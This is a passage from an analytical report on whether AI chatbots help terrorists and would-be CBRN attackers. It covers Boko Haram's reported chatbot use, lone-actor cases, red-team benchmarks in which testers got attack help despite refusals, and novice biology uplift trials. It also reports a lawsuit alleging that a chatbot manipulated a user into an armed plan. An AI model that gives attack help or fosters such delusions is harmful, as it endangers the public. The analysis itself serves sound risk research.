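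The claim that AI made the bombs more powerful is more worrying, because companies train their models to refuse to help with explosives. Several former members reported larger explosions. But fighters can't judge an explosion's power well from a distance, and a group that has been building bombs for over a decade would probably have improved somewhat anyway. Nobody appears to have compared the devices themselves.

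Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, calls AI a "force multiplier" that makes existing tactics more effective without creating new forms of terrorism (Leiden University's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026)). The description fits Boko Haram, but HSToday reports that the interview-based study does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. ASIS International still treats the findings as evidence of uplift.

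### Eighteen deaths and eight jumps

One episode from the study shows how hard it is to decide whether a result counts as uplift. The Nigerian army had dug trenches around its bases, and ISWAP's fighters kept dying in them. Some fighters had seen motorcycles jump over bridges in a film, and they asked a chatbot how to do the same. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump. A former member told Juelich that they could jump the trenches the next time they attacked. Dexter Ingram, a former US State Department official who worked on countering extremism, adds in *The Handler Was the App* that they took the base.

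If those 26 men were all the trainees, fewer than a third succeeded and the rest died. The group went through a great deal of lethal trial and error even though it had the AI. Another former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy."

Calling the result uplift requires knowing what would have happened without the chatbot. If the fighters had still tried to jump, relying on videos and their own mechanics, and had lost 30 men before eight succeeded, then the chatbot saved 12 lives. If they had lost only ten, its advice led to eight more deaths. If the commanders had given up the idea, then all eight successful jumps and all 18 deaths were due to the chatbot. The interviews are consistent with all three possibilities.

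The idea came from the film, the mechanics modified the motorcycles, and the riders dug practice trenches to learn on. Each of these contributions might have been necessary. The group also kept going after so many deaths, a persistence that a chatbot cannot provide and few lone actors could match. But commanders may have accepted those losses partly because the chatbot's confident instructions persuaded them that the jump was possible.

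Better safeguards would not obviously have helped either, since motorcyclists ask about jumps for innocent reasons. Juelich made the same point to AFP and contrasted the question about jumps with questions about explosives.

ISWAP may also have been learning from jihadists in the Sahel, the region to the north and west. The Jamestown Foundation's *ISWAP Raids in Northeastern Nigeria Upset Regional Status Quo* counts 22 attacks on the army's fortified camps between February and late May 2025, and suggests that the group was copying the Sahel jihadists' motorcycle assaults and combat drones. That would explain why ISWAP used motorcycles, but not the jumping.

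Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* reports that ISWAP's attacks rose from 20 in 2024 to 92 in 2025, but this increase does not establish whether AI helped the group. AI training and the drones could each have contributed. Most of the AI use that Juelich's witnesses described took place in 2023 and 2024, before the rise, which weakens the case for a simple AI explanation, although the training may have taken a year to have an effect.

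### How far to trust the witnesses

Juelich has studied Boko Haram for almost a decade, and says it took a lot of trust to get former members to talk about AI (France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026)). Few other researchers could have collected this evidence. But she interviewed only people who had left, survived and agreed to speak to her, and they may differ from those who stayed. Her interviews would also exclude any fighters who died because they followed a chatbot's bad advice while handling explosives.

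Juelich told Al Jazeera that roughly ten of the 27 interviewees discussed the use of AI, so the account of AI units rests on about ten people's memories. Many of the others might have known nothing about it because the factions restricted access, so their silence doesn't count against the finding. According to ADF Magazine, the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024.

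Published accounts disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them mainly to 2023 and 2024, while the Washington Examiner dates them to 2025 and 2026. Small Wars Journal probably confused the interview dates with the period the interviews covered, since AFP says the testimony is about 2023 and 2024, with one witness able to speak about 2025. If the later dates are right, people were recalling conversations with chatbots from one to three years earlier.

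Some ISWAP members may have been repeating their trainers' enthusiasm. A former commander said, "There is nothing we haven't received an answer on," but other members reported refusals. People who run a new unit have an incentive to tell their superiors that it works. Aum's leaders also exaggerated their progress, praising a liquid that was harmless.

Ingram points out that the evidence is testimony rather than server logs. Logs would show what the fighters asked, what the chatbots replied and how often they refused. Even complete logs would not show what the fighters did with the answers, so an analyst would need to match the logs with records of attacks. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that AI companies, intelligence agencies and independent researchers each hold part of this information, and she has proposed a centre where they could combine it.

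The testimony is much stronger evidence that Boko Haram used chatbots than that the chatbots helped. Members of two warring factions gave similar accounts of training and specialist units, and they would have had little opportunity or reason to invent the same story. Klein told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to show.

The witnesses' success in getting round refusals is also limited evidence of how well chatbots' safeguards work. Juelich wrote that users had circumvented "some" of the safeguards, but the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, writes that the study shows how easily terrorist groups can bypass *all* of them. The models are two or three years old, and the study did not test whether the same people could get past newer safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that their systems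 are built to refuse requests for help with weapons and violence. Juelich answers that one company's strong safeguards don't protect society if another company's are weak.

### Why the group stayed with bombs

Boko Haram had technical staff, chatbots and territory to work in, and some former members told Juelich that it had considered mass-casualty weapons. Even so, its use of AI remained conventional. ADF Magazine reports that neither of the group's factions has managed to acquire CBRN weapons.

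This could mean that the leaders asked about such weapons and got no useful help, or that they were never interested enough to ask. The second seems more likely given the tasks the witnesses described. A group fighting an army every week has immediate problems, such as trenches and jammed guns, that a biological weapon would not solve. CSIS likewise expects AI's effect on terrorism to be cumulative rather than revolutionary.

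But two or three years of conventional use is weak evidence about the future. The chatbots of 2023 and 2024 were far less capable than those of late 2026, and a group might reasonably have concluded then that chatbots could not guide a difficult laboratory project. Juelich sees a warning sign in an organisation that is both enthusiastic about AI and open to mass-casualty weapons. The organisation she describes would find it easier to adopt a better chatbot now than in 2022, because it already has people whose job is to consult chatbots.

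### A dozen plots in Europe and North America

The most recent survey of individuals and small cells is ICCT's *Tell me how to make a bomb* (October 2026). It covers violent plots in Europe and North America whose planners used AI to prepare an attack, and excludes those who used it only for propaganda. It identifies about a dozen plots, reporting "at least eleven" since the beginning of 2025 but then analyzing twelve. The twelfth may be an older case, or the first number may not have been updated when a plot was added.

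The ICCT paper opens with a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that he used AI in the "potential planning" of it. Accounts of recent cases typically give about this much detail, which is not enough to tell whether he asked for anything he could not have found quickly with a search engine.

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that monitors terrorist use of the internet, has a much larger count. Ingram reports that its tracker lists more than 30 public cases in which AI was used as an operational assistant for terrorism or other mass violence. The cases are linked to more than 70 deaths. AI played some part in the attacks that killed these people, but they might have died without it.

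AI assistance can be defined very broadly. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) describes a study by the Middle East Media Research Institute that cites the man who killed 14 people in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025, because he had used AI-enabled smart glasses. He had filmed the street with them in advance, which he could have done with a phone. He then drove a truck into a crowd, a method that needs no technical advice.

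Documented cases increased sharply during 2025, according to research by Broekaert and Webber that Small Wars Journal summarises. Ordinary use of chatbots was also growing quickly. If most young men ask a chatbot about their homework, health and holidays, then most young men who plan an attack will probably have asked it something relevant. Police now know to look for these conversations, which raises the count further. The share of attackers who use chatbots would therefore be expected to rise even if the answers never made an attack more likely to succeed.

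### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

On the same day as the New Orleans attack, Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US special forces soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which slightly injured seven people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and guns, and about what he could legally buy. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings.

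OpenAI had an interest in saying so, but its answer is plausible. Most of the questions that police described were factual ones that a search engine handles well, and Livelsberger had years of military training. The chatbot may have saved him some time. He also wrote that the explosion was a "wake up call" and not a terrorist attack, so the absence of other deaths does not show that he failed.

In May 2025 Guy Bartkus, a 25-year-old who thought that people should not be born without their consent, set off a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him, injured four other people and wrecked part of the building. Federal authorities found that he had used an AI chat program to look for information about explosives. They also charged Daniel Park with supplying materials, and said the two men had experimented together at Bartkus's home.

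Bartkus's case is the better candidate for uplift because he had no known training and his bomb was powerful. But he also had a partner, a supply of materials and time to practise. Among earlier self-taught bomb-makers, those advantages distinguished those who succeeded from those who failed better than access to instructions did. Manuals and hobbyists' pages could have answered many of the same questions as a chatbot. A chatbot could have helped him more if it corrected a misunderstanding, but the public record doesn't show whether that happened.

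GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, includes Palm Springs in a growing list of confirmed cases in which extremists discussed an attack with a chatbot. The others include a foiled plot in Singapore, an attempted knife attack on Israeli police officers and a mass stabbing at a school. Attackers have long used knives without instructions, so for knife attacks it makes more sense to ask whether a chatbot helped choose the target or kept the attacker motivated.

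### Delhi and Tumbler Ridge

A car explosion near Delhi's Red Fort on 10 November 2025 killed more than a dozen people and was followed by reports of chatbot use. It falls outside ICCT's geographical limits. Indian investigators linked the attack to a group that included several doctors. How much any chatbot contributed is unclear. Educated people working together could search the technical literature and check one another's understanding, so they needed advice less than Bartkus did, though they were also better able to use it. As with Boko Haram, a claim of uplift would require evidence of a specific problem that the group could not solve until it asked a chatbot.

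In February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, most of them at a school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June over conversations about gun violence. Its staff considered telling the Canadian police but decided the conversations did not show a credible and imminent plan, the company's threshold for contacting police at the time. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting.

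This attack posed no difficult technical problem. A search engine could have answered most practical questions about guns, and the chatbot is more important here as a possible source of warning. Most lone actors reveal something about their plans to other people beforehand. Some now reveal them to a chatbot, and the company that runs it can read what they write. OpenAI knew about this attacker's conversations eight months before the attack.

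Companies can't report everyone who writes about violence, since that would include novelists, gamers and angry teenagers. Suppose that one in 10,000 people whose conversations concern shootings intends to commit one. A screening system that catches 90 percent of those people and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others would report about 110 harmless people for every dangerous one. The police might accept that ratio to prevent a school shooting, but only if they had enough staff to visit everyone reported. The ratio would improve if the company also considered other signs, such as an attempt to buy a weapon.

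Users can also avoid this kind of detection by running a model on their own computers. Any protection from monitoring is therefore likely to work best against impulsive or careless attackers, who have committed many shootings and stabbings, and worst against a disciplined group with technical support.

### When the chatbot affects the wish

Most of the debate about uplift concerns capability, but a few cases suggest that a chatbot can also influence intent. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had discussed the plan with Sarai, a chatbot companion. He believed Sarai was an angel and expected to be reunited with her after death. GNET quotes Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, as saying he knew of no other case in the world in which a chatbot had apparently talked about planning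 an attack, though others are now known.

A lawsuit over the death of a Florida man, Jonathan Gavalas, makes a stronger allegation. According to Ingram, the complaint claims that Google's chatbot Gemini convinced him that it was conscious, in love with him and a prisoner of federal agents. He had been using Gemini for shopping lists two months before he allegedly drove, armed, to a storage site near Miami airport in September 2025 to stop a truck that did not exist. He died by suicide three days later. Google says that the chatbot told him it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line, and no court has decided the case.

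If the allegation is true, the chatbot gave the man both the motive and the plan for an attack that nobody would otherwise have attempted. It added almost nothing to his ability to carry one out, and there was nothing to attack. Chail was mentally ill, and it is hard to tell how much Sarai added to ideas he already had. Ingram thinks recruiters and groups still lead the overwhelming majority of terrorists to violence.

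These two cases are a reason to estimate the number of people who attempt attacks separately from the share who succeed. A chatbot that flatters lonely people could increase the number of attempts, even if those attempts were still very poor. More attempts with knives or cars would still mean more deaths, since even clumsy ones sometimes kill. The increase would matter much less for biological weapons, unless the chatbot could also keep a person working patiently for a year.

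### Tests of what chatbots will say

Several organisations have posed as attackers to find out what chatbots will tell them. On 1 July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism published the first benchmark, or standard test, specifically for terrorist misuse. Its researchers sent 27 AI models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases and judged 32 percent of the responses "genuinely usable", DW reports. Ingram says the models refused outright 57 percent of the time. In another 15 percent of responses they expressed reluctance but gave the material anyway. Refusal rates varied widely by subject and were around 80 percent for explosives.

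The main result was that a third of the responses, spread unevenly over 27 models, were helpful. ICCT misreports this as a third of the *models* giving helpful responses. A company reading ICCT's version could assume its model was among the safe two-thirds, but even models that usually refused may have answered some of the requests.

The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported a similar test in November 2026. Its investigators got information for hypothetical attacks from four leading chatbots despite initial refusals, according to International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). In March, researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence. Eight of the ten chatbots helped them in more than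 half of the responses (The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026)).

The tests are good evidence that safeguards are unreliable. Other people can also repeat them on the newest models to see whether refusals have improved, which is an advantage over the interviews with former fighters. But the questions came from researchers who had no attack to carry out, so nobody had to understand the replies, buy anything, practise, keep a secret or overcome fear. Tech Against Terrorism describes its usable responses as "uplift", and Ingram explains that they had to go beyond what a search engine provides. Its assessors judged only the text, though, and whether a response raises the chance of harm also depends on the reader.

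In Benda and Doctor's American bombing cases, about 9 percent of the plots failed for technical or operational reasons, so better advice could have rescued at most nine in 100. As a rough estimate, if each of those nine plotters had asked a chatbot one crucial question, with a 32 percent chance of a usable answer, about three would have received help. Fewer than three would have succeeded, since some would have misapplied the advice or had another problem as well.

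This could be too low. The benchmark was deliberately conservative. It used single questions in English and covered only 26 of the 151 types of misuse that Tech Against Terrorism had identified. Boko Haram's units asked more than one question, and a conversation that lasts for weeks, in which the user describes what went wrong and asks again, may help far more than the best single answer. Chatbots might also attract people who would otherwise never have started a plot.

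To measure that, researchers need to watch novices do harmless practical work with a chatbot's help and compare them with others who have only a search engine.

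## Trials that gave novices AI help with biology

Uplift trials make the kind of comparison that Karnofsky proposed, using harmless tasks in place of work on a weapon. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone, then compare how well the two groups do. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more able or motivated than people who don't.

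### Attack plans on paper

Early trials tested planning. In one, published by RAND in 2024, 15 teams planned biological attacks on paper, some with an AI model from summer 2023 and some without. According to Gupta and colleagues, the two sets of plans did not differ significantly in viability. If AI had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least as large about 64 percent of the time. But a trial with 15 teams can detect only a very large effect.

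Gupta and colleagues' own study covered all four types of CBRN weapon. Volunteers with little or no relevant scientific training planned attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. The researchers chose the weapon and the target, and gave each volunteer the life history and motives of a fictional attacker to imitate. Some volunteers used the AI model from the start, some used it on a second day to improve a plan they had written without it, and some never used it. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. They sometimes rated AI-assisted instructions as highly as an expert's, but the researchers could confirm a material improvement only for radiological weapons. Few radiological plotters in START's data used an agent, and a better plan might not have enabled the rest to do so.

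### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hands-on trials are rarer, and the early ones were small or short. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public one. LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots. The paper's senior authors were Joe Torres of Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, and Luca Righetti, who wrote the GovAI report on bioterrorism.

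The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Half were studying a biological subject. The volunteers could attend 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the materials were harmless and the tasks did not form one continuous project. The main measure was whether a volunteer completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

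The volunteers received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which of the laboratory's supplies they needed. The AI group could use any of the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen dangerous biology questions. All the volunteers had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

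Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or raising them to more than two and a half times what they would have been. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also says that one or two lucky participants can swing a result based on so few successes.

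The researchers chose the size of the trial expecting about 19 percent of people to finish without AI and 40 percent with it. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Biologists and experienced forecasters had also predicted too many successes, 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. If 27 percent had been right, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished. The trial is therefore good evidence against an effect as large as the experts expected, but poor evidence that AI gave no help.

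### Partial progress

The results for single tasks are more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 69 percent of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Among volunteers who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 80 percent in the AI group and 63 percent in the other, which was a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts.

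Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of the steps, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the other group. In a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, the AI group's estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times the other group's, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.3, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Amodei estimated that AI in mid-2025 was doubling or perhaps tripling the likelihood of success. Both ranges include a doubling but not a tripling.

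An attacker has to finish a biological weapon to hurt anyone with it. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who get further in eight weeks may be more likely to finish eventually. This is plausible for someone who can keep working, but the only step on which the AI group fell behind was the last step of the DNA task. It had been ahead at every earlier step of that task.

### Better answers on a screen

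*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, found a much larger effect. ("In silico" means done on a computer.) The study gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and computer tasks, some taking up to 13 hours. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with AI and working without it. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, each did their tasks either with AI or without it.

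Novices with AI answered over 17 percent of the questions correctly, compared with about 5 percent for novices without it. The paper describes the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares the two groups' odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones). The AI group's accuracy was about three and a half times as high. The researchers had expert results for four sets of questions, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. The experts had worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

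AI made no clear difference on one task, which concerned virology. Participants without AI scored slightly higher, 58 percent against 53. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed much of AI's advantage. If they are right, part of AI's benefit is help finding the right document, which would be worth little to an attacker who already had it. They also accidentally left out part of this task's instructions, so the result is shaky.

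### Why help on screen did not carry over to the bench

The two studies used models from the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so newer technology can't explain the difference.

A more likely reason is that a correct answer completes an on-screen task but only one stage of a laboratory project. If 60 percent of novices find a workable plan with a search engine and 90 percent find one with AI, but only one in ten of those with a plan can carry it out in the laboratory, then 6 percent succeed without AI and 9 percent with it. In groups of 76 people, that is about five successes against seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

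Novices also struggle to recognise bad advice. Zhang and colleagues' participants averaged only about 45 percent on AI-assisted answers in which they were completely confident. A wrong answer that loses one mark in an on-screen test can waste a week in a laboratory. Kenney's explosives expert saw the same weakness in readers of bomb manuals.

Some skills are also easier to learn by watching. In Hong and colleagues' trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the people using AI came to think it was helping them less, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

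Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the models themselves caused some of the failures. With colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, they reviewed the volunteers' notebooks and conversations with AI. In the DNA task, 56 of the 60 AI-assisted volunteers who requested materials seemed to have chosen correctly, but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most lacked manual skill. But the notebooks showed that many had requested extra materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had made choices that could have worked, so the success rate at the manual stage may have been 41 percent rather than 21 percent.

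If all 60 had started with workable choices and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose well may also have been more careful in their lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and that the older models handled badly worded questions much worse. Repeating the trial with current models would probably show a bigger benefit, at least on this task.

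### Models released since the trial

No published laboratory trial of novices appears to cover the models of 2026. One reason, Righetti writes in an essay for the evaluation group METR (2026), is that companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. He proposes large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, but he thinks a shortage of people who can run such studies is a bigger obstacle than money.

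In the meantime, companies rely on judgement. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 said the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. To judge an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had drawn on expert assessments, automated tests and two uplift trials, one on virology protocols and the other on a catastrophic scenario.

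*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several new biology tests in OpenAI's report on its November model, GPT-6.2. In one, the model predicted the results of unpublished experiments, and in another it carried out simulated laboratory work. These tests measure what the model can do by itself, which can differ greatly from what a novice can do with it. Anthropic released its November model as Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, and as Claude Mythos 5.2, which organisations must apply to use (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Hong and colleagues' volunteers used models without biology filters, so a repeat of their trial would measure how much the less restricted Mythos 5.2 could help a novice, rather than how much help a member of the public would get.

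| Source | Models covered | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | From summer 2023 | 15 teams wrote attack plans | No significant difference |
| Hong and colleagues | From mid-2025 | 153 novices did laboratory work | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | From mid-2025 | 57 novices did questions and computer tasks | Over 17% correct with AI, about 5% without |
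| Gupta and colleagues | One model before release | Non-experts wrote attack plans | Material uplift for radiological plans only |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Company's overall judgement | Could meaningfully help make a known weapon |

Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many questions in older biology tests no longer distinguish between models. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks that experts think matter most for real-world risk. Companies are also testing practical skills more directly. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in which a model has to interpret raw results, including ambiguous images and failed experiments. A model that did this reliably could give a novice the feedback that Aum's biologists lacked.

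Automation might remove some of the manual work. Scientists in Shanghai have built a laboratory in which AI agents turn written requests into experiments, but people prepared its supplies and dealt with equipment failures. Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that the project does not show that a novice could do dangerous work in the laboratory.

### Can laboratory skill be put into words?

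A dispute about tacit knowledge, meaning skills that are hard to put into words, underlies these results. Ouagrham-Gormley considers it a major barrier to biological weapons. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper published in December 2025, Brent and McKelvey argue that experts have overstated this barrier. They had made the argument in June, writing that safety assessments underestimate the danger by assuming that making such weapons requires tacit knowledge.

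Their main historical example is the Norwegian bomber Breivik, who carried out complex chemical work to make his explosive. They also consider past efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses. From these examples they identify the elements of a successful technical project, and argue that language models can describe them in words. They then question three models from 2024 and judge that each gives accurate guidance for recreating a known virus. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

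Breivik is a weak precedent for biology because he could test his explosives and because other self-taught bomb-makers failed. The conversations with the models show only that the authors judged the text accurate. Hong and colleagues later gave 77 novices newer models and a fully equipped laboratory, and 73 did not complete the core tasks within eight weeks. This result seriously weakens the claim that the 2024 models could already guide a motivated user, unless most users would succeed with more time.

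The same trial also supports part of Brent and McKelvey's argument. Five novices completed the core tasks with no AI and no teacher, so the need for tacit knowledge did not stop everyone. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because students usually learn it from a mentor.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock, Mak and several colleagues at SecureBio suggest a way to reconcile these findings. They divide tacit knowledge by how long it takes to acquire. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a protocol reliably in weeks or months. Diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, and note that American universities awarded 131,500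 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022. However, most of those students had teachers to correct them and no reason to hide their work.

*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article on a Georgetown University website, takes the opposite view, arguing that assessments of AI give too much weight to knowledge that people can write down and too little to tacit knowledge, joining the stages of a project and building a lasting organisation. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* likewise argues that AI will help less, at least for now, if the hard part is physical work that depends on feel and judgement.

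The two sides disagree most about whether someone could cause mass harm using only the skills a beginner can learn in a few months. Hong and colleagues' trial can't settle this, because the volunteers never had to connect the tasks and the trial didn't cover the later stages of an attack. Aum's biologists probably failed at the first stage, so their experience can't settle it either.

### How volunteers differ from attackers

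The trial's success rate of 5 to 7 percent might be too high or too low for real attackers, and so might its estimate of AI's benefit. A difference between the volunteers and real attackers can make one of these figures too high and the other too low.

The volunteers' success rate is too high an estimate for most plotters, because the volunteers were paid to persist. The researchers paid them by the hour and added a bonus for completing the study, and 128 of the 153 attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. In Hadshar's cases, roughly half of the plotters kept going for three months without such pay. Because payment kept both groups coming back, the trial could not show whether AI helps people persist. If it does, the trial understates AI's benefit. However, Zhang and colleagues found more signs of frustration in the answers of people using AI, which may mean that AI makes people less likely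 to persist.

Because of the time limit, the success rate understates how often a determined attacker would succeed. All the sessions together came to 156 hours, less than Breivik claimed to have spent on instructions alone, while Karnofsky's hypothetical novice has six months. More time would help both groups, so its effect on the gap between them is hard to predict. People without AI might catch up, or people with AI, who were ahead on the intermediate steps, might go on to finish the work.

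Secrecy would make nearly everything harder for an attacker, so he should succeed less often than the volunteers, who had a working laboratory, free supplies and unlimited attempts, and could fail without attracting attention. Al-Qaeda never got its biologists reliable access to a dangerous strain, and Aum was afraid to order one. AI could still be more useful to an attacker than to a volunteer if it saved him some failed attempts, since each new purchase might expose him. It would be less useful if he avoided asking important questions because he thought the AI company might be reading them.

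The researchers also blocked email and messaging, so the volunteers had to work without human advice. These conditions match those of a cautious lone actor fairly well. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, point out that AI combines the adaptability of a human guide with the security of working alone. A plotter who looks for a human guide may find an informant, as several Americans in contact with the Islamic State did. The trial is a worse model of groups such as Aum or Boko Haram, whose members could divide the work and check one another's mistakes. Such groups would probably succeed more often than isolated novices, but AI might add less if members could already answer one another's questions.

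The difference between volunteers and attackers that is hardest to allow for is their state of mind. The volunteers had agreed to follow rules and had no grievance, no leader to please and no fear of infecting themselves. Aum's leaders believed in weapons that did not work and overruled the people who warned them. A similar attacker would probably benefit less from good advice than a student in Boston did. But a few attackers will want to succeed far more than any paid volunteer does.

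Attackers may also be better at using AI than the trial's volunteers. METR notes that many volunteers may have been slow to learn to use the models well, and 40 percent never uploaded a picture of their work. Boko Haram's units, by contrast, had trainers and full-time specialists. We can learn little from the trial about such people, or about the moderately skilled attackers who worry Moulange. Righetti wants researchers to start designing trials for experts now, although experts are harder to recruit and their success is harder to define.

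## From the record to a probability: past forecasts and a 2025 risk model

Experts were estimating the probability of a major CBRN attack long before chatbots became a concern. Several of those forecasts covered periods that have now ended without the predicted attacks, but this is weaker evidence that the forecasts were wrong than it seems. Newer estimates, such as Righetti's model of lone-actor epidemics, split the risk into factors. Much of each estimate is still guesswork, but readers can see which parts are guesses.

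### Two warnings from the 2000s

In late 2004 and early 2005, US senator Richard Lugar asked specialists in arms control and national security to estimate the chance of four kinds of attack somewhere in the world within ten years. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports answers from 85 of the 132 people he contacted.

| Attack within ten years | Median answer | Average answer |
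|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological attack by terrorists | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical attack by terrorists | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radioactive "dirty bomb" affecting much of a city | 40% | 39.8% |

Lugar suggested that the combined risk over the decade was as high as 70 percent. Nearly 20 years later, none of these attacks had happened, according to *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a Johns Hopkins University study by Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024). Al-Qaeda in Iraq and the Islamic State did use chemicals in those years, but the chemicals themselves killed few people, and Lugar had asked about a major attack with numerous deaths.

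The quiet decade does not prove the average respondent wrong, because an event with a 30 percent chance usually does not happen. It refutes only the most extreme answers, such as those of the four people who were certain of a nuclear attack. Among the other answers, it favours lower estimates without ruling out higher ones. Someone who put the combined risk at 70 percent gave a quiet decade a 30 percent chance, while someone who put it at 5 percent gave it a 95 percent chance, so the outcome favours the lower estimate by about three to one.

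Some of the answers looked odd even in 2005. The median respondent thought a nuclear explosion more likely than a major chemical attack, and four in five expected terrorists rather than a government to be behind a nuclear explosion. Yet Aum had already used sarin, and no terrorist had ever had a nuclear weapon. Booker and colleagues also found a large cluster of answers between 50 and 59 percent, and people often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea.

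Lugar had picked people whose opinions he valued, and he warned that the survey was not a scientific poll. Nearly 80 percent of respondents thought their own government spent too little on stopping the spread of these weapons, and none thought it spent too much. Carl Bialik of the *Wall Street Journal* argued at the time that experts tend to overstate such risks because a greater danger makes their expertise more valuable (quoted in Baxter, Booker and Scouras 2024). Most later works ignored Lugar's caution. The Bellona Foundation, an environmental group, ran a headline that presented the 70 percent estimate for any kind of attack as the chance of nuclear terrorism. Even Righetti cites the survey as putting the five-year risk at 50 percent, though Lugar wrote "as high as 50%".

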